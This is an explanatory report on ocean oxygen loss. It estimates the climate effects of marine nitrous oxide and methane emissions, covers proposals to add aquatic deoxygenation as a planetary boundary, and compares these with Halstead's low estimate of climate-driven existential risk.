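Microbes make nitrous oxide in two ways, and oxygen affects both. Some turn ammonium into nitrate, and release more nitrous oxide as a by-product when oxygen is low. Others, the denitrifying microbes, turn nitrate into nitrous oxide and then into harmless nitrogen gas. A trace of oxygen stops this process at nitrous oxide, which then escapes. In fully anoxic water, denitrifying microbes complete the process and even remove nitrous oxide from the water. Nitrous oxide therefore comes mostly from the edges of oxygen minimum zones, and spreading anoxia would not increase emissions indefinitely.

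Over a century, a tonne of nitrous oxide warms the planet as much as 273 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The ocean emits roughly 5 to 9 million tonnes a year, equivalent to 1.3 to 2.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Fossil fuels emit about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If the ocean's emissions doubled, the extra warming effect would be 3 to 7 per cent of that from fossil carbon dioxide. Nitrous oxide stays in the air for more than a century, so the extra gas would build up slowly and eventually add about 0.1 to 0.3°C of warming.

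Models project less than a doubling of the ocean's nitrous oxide emissions. In simulations of strong warming, emissions fall by several per cent this century because less organic matter sinks. They rise above today's level only in later centuries, by perhaps a fifth, as low-oxygen water spreads. Meissner and colleagues report record emissions from some low-oxygen zones in recent years, which is a reason for caution about these projections.

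Methane from the sea is a smaller problem. Microbes in oxygen-free mud produce large amounts of it, but other microbes consume most of it in the sediment and the water above. The ocean releases only about 5 to 15 million tonnes a year, out of nearly 600 million from all sources. Over a century, a year of these emissions causes about 1 per cent or less of the warming caused by a year of fossil carbon dioxide emissions. Low oxygen would let more methane reach the surface, especially in shallow water, but even doubling the ocean's emissions would add only a few hundredths of a degree of warming.

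| Change in the ocean | Compared with carbon dioxide from fossil fuels | Eventual warming | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| The carbon pump stops completely | 31 to 41 years of present emissions | 1.3 to 1.7°C | Over several centuries, though no projection includes it |
| The carbon pump weakens by a quarter | 8 to 10 years of present emissions | 0.4 to 0.5°C | Over several centuries |
| Nitrous oxide emissions double | 3 to 7% of present emissions each year | 0.1 to 0.3°C | Over a century or more after the doubling |
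| Methane emissions double | About 1% or less of present emissions each year | A few hundredths of a degree | Within decades of the doubling |

These effects would add to warming from fossil fuels, and the added warmth would remove more oxygen from the ocean. But if the pump weakened by a quarter and nitrous oxide emissions doubled, the added warming would be less than 1°C, spread over centuries. People could cause or prevent that much warming through their emissions within a few decades.

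### How heat, acid and overfishing add to the harm

The fisheries projections are averages over decades, but fish often die in short, extreme episodes. Warmth makes low oxygen deadlier, so a marine heatwave in oxygen-poor water can suffocate fish that would survive either condition alone. In *Projecting Impacts of Marine Heatwaves and Their Effects on Long‐Term Changes*, adding heatwaves to a model as much as doubles the projected loss of animal life if animals resist heat poorly, but makes almost no difference if they resist it well. The paper cites Fredston and colleagues, who found that past heatwaves had no significant effect on catches worldwide, so the milder result may be closer to the truth so far.

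Coral reefs face several of these pressures at once. Heat bleaches corals, and acidification slows the growth of their skeletons. Meissner and colleagues report that 13 per cent of reefs now experience severe hypoxia and that 31 per cent would by the end of the century if emissions stayed high. Reef fish feed many of the island communities with the fewest alternatives. A reef can lose most of its fish within a few years, long before the global average falls noticeably.

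Overfishing leaves many fish stocks with little room for further decline. About 62.4 per cent of assessed stocks are within sustainable limits, down from 64.5 per cent in FAO's previous count, though Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, notes that part of the fall comes from a change of method. Large stocks are generally in better condition, so sustainable stocks supply 72.6 per cent of landings.

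The evidence on how fishing and warming interact is mixed. Lotze and colleagues found that adding fishing to their models hardly changed the effect of warming. Blanchard and Novaglio expect the combined losses to be larger and more complex, and note that their models cannot simulate abrupt changes caused by several pressures together. The cod stock off Newfoundland, for example, collapsed around 1990 after decades of heavy fishing and had only partly recovered more than thirty years later. Governments can reduce this risk sooner than they can cool the sea, because well-managed stocks often begin to recover within a decade.

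The most serious combination would be a loss of fish while harvests are failing. Soybeans could replace the marine catch using little land, but only if farms are working normally. The largest losses of fish occur late this century on the high-emissions path, when heat and drought would also be reducing harvests in much of the tropics. Countries such as Indonesia would then need to import more food when other countries had less to sell.

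## How researchers rate the danger to humanity

Some ocean scientists rank oxygen loss among the gravest threats to the stability of the planet. One detailed assessment of climate change as a whole puts the risk that it will directly cause human extinction at no more than about 1 in 100,000. These ratings conflict less than they seem to, because only the second is about human extinction.

### The case for a tenth planetary boundary

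The planetary boundaries framework covers nine processes that keep the Earth in a state like the Holocene, the mild, stable period of the past 12,000 years in which people developed farming and cities. Dissolved oxygen is not one of the nine, but the framework does limit the phosphorus flowing into the sea. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Boundaries* explains that scientists choose one or more measurements of each process's condition, called control variables, and set a safe level for each. For climate change, one control variable is the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. The scientists' range of uncertainty runs from 350 to 450 parts per million, and they set the boundary at the cautious end, 350. Risk increases beyond a boundary and eventually reaches a high-risk zone, where the evidence of likely damage is strong. The institute's yearly report, Planetary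 Health Check (2026), finds that people have crossed seven of the nine boundaries.

Rose, Ferrer and colleagues (2024), in *Aquatic deoxygenation as a planetary boundary and key regulator of Earth system stability*, propose adding the loss of oxygen from all the world's waters to the list of planetary boundaries. This includes lakes, where surface water has lost 5.5 per cent of its oxygen since 1980 and deep water 18.6 per cent. Their proposed control variable is the share of the total habitat, by area and by volume, that is anoxic. Without oxygen, microbes switch to other ways of respiring, which changes how nitrogen, phosphorus, sulphur, iron, mercury and carbon move through the water. Hypoxia is harder to define because species need different amounts of oxygen. One small crustacean can grow at 0.06 milligrams of oxygen per litre, while brook trout avoid water with less than 5.

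The main argument for a new boundary is that oxygen loss both results from other global changes and affects them. Warming and fertiliser remove oxygen from the water. The loss frees phosphorus from sediment, shrinks animals' ranges and raises emissions of nitrous oxide. The most oxygen-poor zones fill only 0.35 per cent of the ocean but produce about half of its nitrous oxide. Rose and colleagues also describe a loop, so far only theoretical, in which denitrification favours nitrogen-fixing plankton, and microbes use up still more nitrate and oxygen when these plankton sink and decay.

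Some of the interactions work the other way. Sediment under low-oxygen water buries more organic carbon, for example, so Rose and colleagues find the net effect on the climate hard to predict. Other interactions may have only small effects. For example, even if the ocean's nitrous oxide emissions doubled, the eventual warming would be only about 0.1 to 0.3°C.

In *Why aquatic deoxygenation belongs in the planetary boundary framework*, Ferrer, Pezner and colleagues (2025) called for the framework's next update to include oxygen loss. In June 2026, Ferrer, Levin and other researchers published a longer review describing how oxygen loss interacts with all nine existing boundaries, according to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Underwater Oxygen Loss Threatens Earth’s Stability, Researchers Warn*. Gizmodo's *Earth’s Oceans Are Rapidly Losing Oxygen. It Could Destabilize the Planet* quotes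 the review's conclusion that oxygen loss is approaching an "unsafe space", with effects "likely to be irreversible in our lifetimes". In the framework, "unsafe" means outside the range in which scientists are confident that the Earth will stay in a Holocene-like state.

### The missing limit

None of these proposals gives a number for the boundary. Rose and colleagues place it at the point where low oxygen causes severe or abrupt ecological changes that together threaten other Earth processes. They write that the world's waters are approaching such thresholds, but leave the thresholds and the distance to them for later research to calculate. Without those figures, the claim is hard to check for the planet as a whole. The evidence is much stronger for individual lakes and coasts, many of which have already lost most of their animal life.

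*The ocean* (Mathesius, Kaiser and colleagues, 2026), from the Potsdam institute that maintains the framework, lists oxygen loss, ocean warming and changes in marine life as under review. The table shows the candidate measures and what scientists know about each.

| Candidate measure | Proposed by | Present knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Anoxic share of habitat | Rose and colleagues | Well under 1% of the ocean's volume, but about four times as much in 2010 as in 1960 |
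| Dissolved oxygen concentration | Mathesius and colleagues and the June 2026 review | Down about 2% in the ocean as a whole since 1960 |
| Volume of hypoxic water | Mathesius and colleagues | Climate models disagree on the future trend |
| How close water is to saturation | June 2026 review | Nearly saturated at the surface, far less so at depth |
| Changes in oxygen-sensitive plants and animals | June 2026 review | Scarce data, especially for tropical species |
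| Metabolic index | June 2026 review | Falls by 10 to 25% over much of the deep ocean by 2650 in a simulation that ended emissions in 2020 |

Mathesius and colleagues judge any new control variable by three criteria. The process should help to keep the Earth in a Holocene-like state, disturbing it should be able to cause large-scale or irreversible change, and scientists should be able to measure it reliably over time. Oxygen loss meets the second criterion because their wording includes slow change, and the deep sea will go on losing oxygen for centuries. Measurement is a bigger obstacle, since the best estimate of the ocean's loss over fifty years has an error range of more than 40 per cent either way.

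Researchers also disagree about whether a separate planetary boundary for ocean oxygen loss would help. Meng and Fan (2026), in *Integrating the ocean into the Planetary Boundaries framework*, report a discussion in which Ariel Pezner, one of the proposal's advocates, argued that leaving oxygen out could delay policy, funding and research. She saw no reason for ocean acidification to have its own boundary if oxygen loss did not, since carbon dioxide emissions drive both. Sam Dupont, a marine biologist at the University of Gothenburg, agreed that oxygen loss is a serious threat but preferred to give the ocean more weight within the existing boundaries. He regards the framework mainly as a communication tool and thinks a single global number for any pressure is impractical, because exposure and sensitivity vary widely from place to place.

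### Why crossing a boundary is a different claim from an existential threat

The Potsdam institute states that crossing a boundary does not imply immediate catastrophe or the crossing of a tipping point. Carbon dioxide passed its boundary of 350 parts per million around 1988, when about 5 billion people were alive, and more than 8 billion are alive now. Civilisation can therefore continue for decades past a boundary, but this does not make the boundary wrong, because the effects of carbon dioxide build up over centuries.

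Ozone depletion is one of the nine planetary boundaries, but Bostrom classes it as a global, endurable harm, not an existential risk. People can also suffer badly while the planet as a whole stays within its limits. Dupont said he once took the "safe operating space" to mean conditions that prevent dramatic harm to nature and society, but he now thinks people will suffer increasingly before the Earth truly leaves the Holocene.

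Advocates of an oxygen boundary mostly describe harm to people that falls short of extinction. GEOMAR, the German ocean research centre where Oschlies works, presented the 2024 proposal as a warning of "a major threat to the livelihoods of large parts of society". But some of the advocates' comparisons make that distinction less clear. Ferrer and colleagues write that the sea loses 961 teramoles of oxygen a decade, which they equate with the amount about 320 million people breathe in a lifetime. People do not breathe dissolved oxygen, and 961 teramoles is less than 0.003 per cent of the oxygen in the air.

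The phosphorus boundary comes closest to an existential concern, because it is meant to prevent widespread ocean anoxia. People already release about twice as much phosphorus as it allows, but in Watson and colleagues' model, the present input would take well over 100,000 years to make the whole ocean anoxic.

### Halstead's estimate

*Climate Change & Longtermism*, a 2022 report by Halstead, estimates how likely climate change is to end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Halstead, who helped set up a climate fund at the donor organisation Founders Pledge, built several models of the direct risk of human extinction and struggled to get any of them above 1 in 100,000 over all time. His best guess for the indirect risk of existential catastrophe, chiefly through war between major powers, is also about 1 in 100,000, and he struggled to get it above 1 in 1,000.

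These figures cover climate change as a whole, so neither is an estimate for oxygen loss. Halstead's chapter on tipping points has no section on ocean anoxia. The tipping points that worry him most are sudden changes in cloud cover, the collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation and the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. Any danger from phosphorus in fertiliser is also outside his subject. Andrew Watson, who led the phosphorus study, was one of the report's expert reviewers, although Halstead takes sole responsibility for its conclusions.

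Much of his reasoning concerns how much carbon people could burn. He estimates that recoverable fossil fuels contain 1 to 3 trillion tonnes of carbon, and that the Siberian eruptions at the end of the Permian released 30 to 40 trillion. Burning all the recoverable fuel would most likely warm the planet by 7°C, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C, but he finds it hard to think of a plausible way that people would burn it all. Under 2022 policies, he expected about 2.7°C of warming.

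One researcher's highest estimate of the carbon that people could extract as fossil fuel is about 3 trillion tonnes. If he is right, the simulation to the year 8000 by Oschlies and colleagues exaggerates the danger, because it releases 5.1 trillion tonnes. Keeling and colleagues, however, use 5 trillion tonnes as the amount that people might ever extract. The limit depends on technology and prices as much as on geology, because extracting very deep or poor coal would require new ways to mine it.

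Halstead also draws on fossil evidence that extinction events killed an average of 15 to 20 per cent of the world's genera in the 80 million years up to the early Jurassic. In the 145 million years since the end of the Jurassic, the average has been about 5 per cent, and only the event that killed the large dinosaurs exceeded 15 per cent. He discusses the theory that warming was deadlier in the earlier period because of its ecology and geography, with most land joined in a single continent, Pangaea. Life has also survived several periods more than 17°C warmer than today.

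The fossil argument is stronger on the amount of warming than on its speed. By Halstead's figures, the Palaeocene–Eocene warming was about 0.05°C per century, while current policy would lead to 1.5°C this century, 30 times as fast. The record since the Jurassic is also probably less reassuring than he suggests, because older counts put the losses in the Cretaceous anoxic event at perhaps a quarter of marine genera.

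### Why marine extinctions are a poor guide to human extinction

Even a repeat of the end-Permian extinction at sea would not obviously end humanity. Warm, oxygen-poor water suffocated sea animals, but people keep a constant body temperature and breathe air. The evidence that hydrogen sulphide from the sea also harmed life on land is weak, and heat and drought would threaten people whether or not the sea lost its oxygen.

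Species loss could harm people by damaging farming. Halstead considers whether climate change, deforestation, hunting and pollution together could make ecosystems collapse, causing world agriculture to collapse too, and judges the risk minimal. The case for minimal risk is even stronger for losses at sea, because most crops do not depend on marine species.

The fossil record is better evidence about extinction than about the collapse of civilisation. It shows which species survived, but not how cities, trade or governments respond to losing a major source of food. A society can fail even if most of its members survive, so the indirect routes to disaster matter more than the direct ones.

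### Cascades between causes

Kemp and colleagues argue in *Climate Endgame* that examining one cause at a time is not enough to rule out catastrophe. Warming could cause food shortages, economic damage and conflict at the same time, each worsening the others until they overwhelmed societies that would have survived any one of them. Warming could also trigger other disasters, such as war, or leave people less able to recover from them.

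Links between disasters can make them much more likely to happen together. Suppose that in a given decade a failed fishery, a run of bad harvests and a regional war each have a 10 per cent chance. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.1 per cent. If the failed fishery raises the chance of bad harvests to 50 per cent, and the two together raise the chance of war to 50 per cent, the chance of all three is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5 per cent, 25 times as high. These numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real links well enough.

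In the discussion that Meng and Fan report, Deliang Chen, an Earth system scientist at Tsinghua University, said science still lacks a robust account of how such failures spread. In *The ocean within planetary boundaries*, Dai, Fan and colleagues (2026) suggest one sequence to investigate, in which changes in circulation lead to oxygen loss, damaged ecosystems and declining fisheries. The early steps are well supported, but a global catastrophe would require further steps on land, beyond the decline of fisheries.

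Halstead accepts that climate change can add to conflict but doubts that the effect is large. Researchers agree that so far climate has influenced civil wars much less than economic development and the strength of governments have, though they disagree about the future. They propose that climate contributes to conflict mainly by damaging farming. Halstead finds it hard to see warming as an important cause of war between the United States and either Russia or China, but finds it more plausible between India and Pakistan. He notes that other dangers, such as engineered viruses, also have indirect effects, and he expects these to be larger where the direct danger is larger.

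For the argument to apply to oxygen loss, the loss must also make a difference to the cascade. If heat and drought would cause the same harvest failures and war anyway, a healthier sea would prevent little of the harm. The marine catch supplies about 0.4 per cent of the world's calories, so losing it is unlikely to make a manageable global food shortage unmanageable, though it could do so in countries that rely on fish.

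The compound argument is more persuasive for recovery after some other disaster. If a war or pandemic killed nine in ten people and the survivors could still land today's catch, seafood would give each of them about 130 kilocalories and 20 grams of protein a day. That is ten times as much as now and roughly 40 per cent of the protein an adult needs. Losing a fifth of the catch would reduce each survivor's protein by 4 grams a day, which would matter to hungry people but would rarely decide whether a society could rebuild. With fewer boats and less fuel, the survivors would probably catch far less, which would let many stocks grow.

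One of the worst cases Halstead considers combines about 5°C of warming with a further 8°C from changes in clouds, which some models suggest could happen within years or decades once carbon dioxide exceeds 1,200 parts per million. He thinks hundreds of millions of people could plausibly die, although he finds it hard to construct a realistic path to that concentration. The total of 13°C exceeds the almost 10°C that Niemeyer and colleagues simulated, so anoxia might spread further than their results suggest. By then, however, the heat would already have caused a catastrophe on land, which the state of the sea would make worse.

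### What the disagreement turns on

Part of the dispute is about definitions. Advocates of an oxygen boundary ask whether the Earth will stay in a Holocene-like state, while Halstead asks whether humanity will survive and keep its prospects. If a third of marine species vanished but farming continued, that would be a disaster by the first standard but not an existential catastrophe by the second. Someone could therefore accept both the boundary and Halstead's estimate.

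The time horizon matters because the most severe oxygen loss is thousands of years away, and some economists give future welfare less weight simply because it comes later. Halstead points out that at a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, one death today outweighs more than 100 deaths in 500 years. In the worst case of Watson and colleagues, the ocean becomes anoxic within about 2,000 years. At the same rate, one death today would count as much as 1.01²⁰⁰⁰, or about 440 million, deaths in 2,000 years, so the deaths of 8.2 billion people, the current world population, would count about as much as 19 deaths today.

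Halstead rejects discounting the lives of distant generations, so that does not explain his low estimate. Someone who gives future lives full weight can still worry less about a slow danger than a fast one, unless the outcome is already unavoidable. Past emissions have made centuries of oxygen loss in the deep sea unavoidable, but no model shows that they have done the same for global anoxia.

The disagreement over the burden of proof may be the hardest to settle. The founders of the planetary boundaries framework set boundaries at the cautious end of the evidence because the Holocene is the only state of the planet they know can support modern civilisation. On this view, anyone who thinks a very different ocean would be tolerable has to show it. Halstead separates warnings about what will happen if nobody acts from predictions a person would bet on, and he is mainly interested in the predictions.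 A warning can be worth heeding even if the event is unlikely, so a cautious boundary and a low probability estimate can both be reasonable.

An estimate of a very small probability is also reliable only if the reasoning behind it is right. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that Halstead's analysis contains a serious mistake, and that in that case the true risk is 1 in 100. This alone adds a risk of 1 in 10,000, ten times his best guess. A mistake about the ocean is plausible because models reproduce only about half of the measured oxygen loss. *Opportunities for Earth Observation to Inform Risk Management for Ocean Tipping Points* takes this gap as a sign that the models may lack feedbacks that increase oxygen demand.

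But the same calculation would raise the estimated risk of any poorly understood process, and both of its inputs are guesses. A missing feedback could double the ocean's oxygen loss without creating a way for that loss to kill people on land. To raise the existential risk much, the mistake would have to be about how human survival depends on the sea, where the oxygen in the air and the food from farms leave a much wider margin for error.
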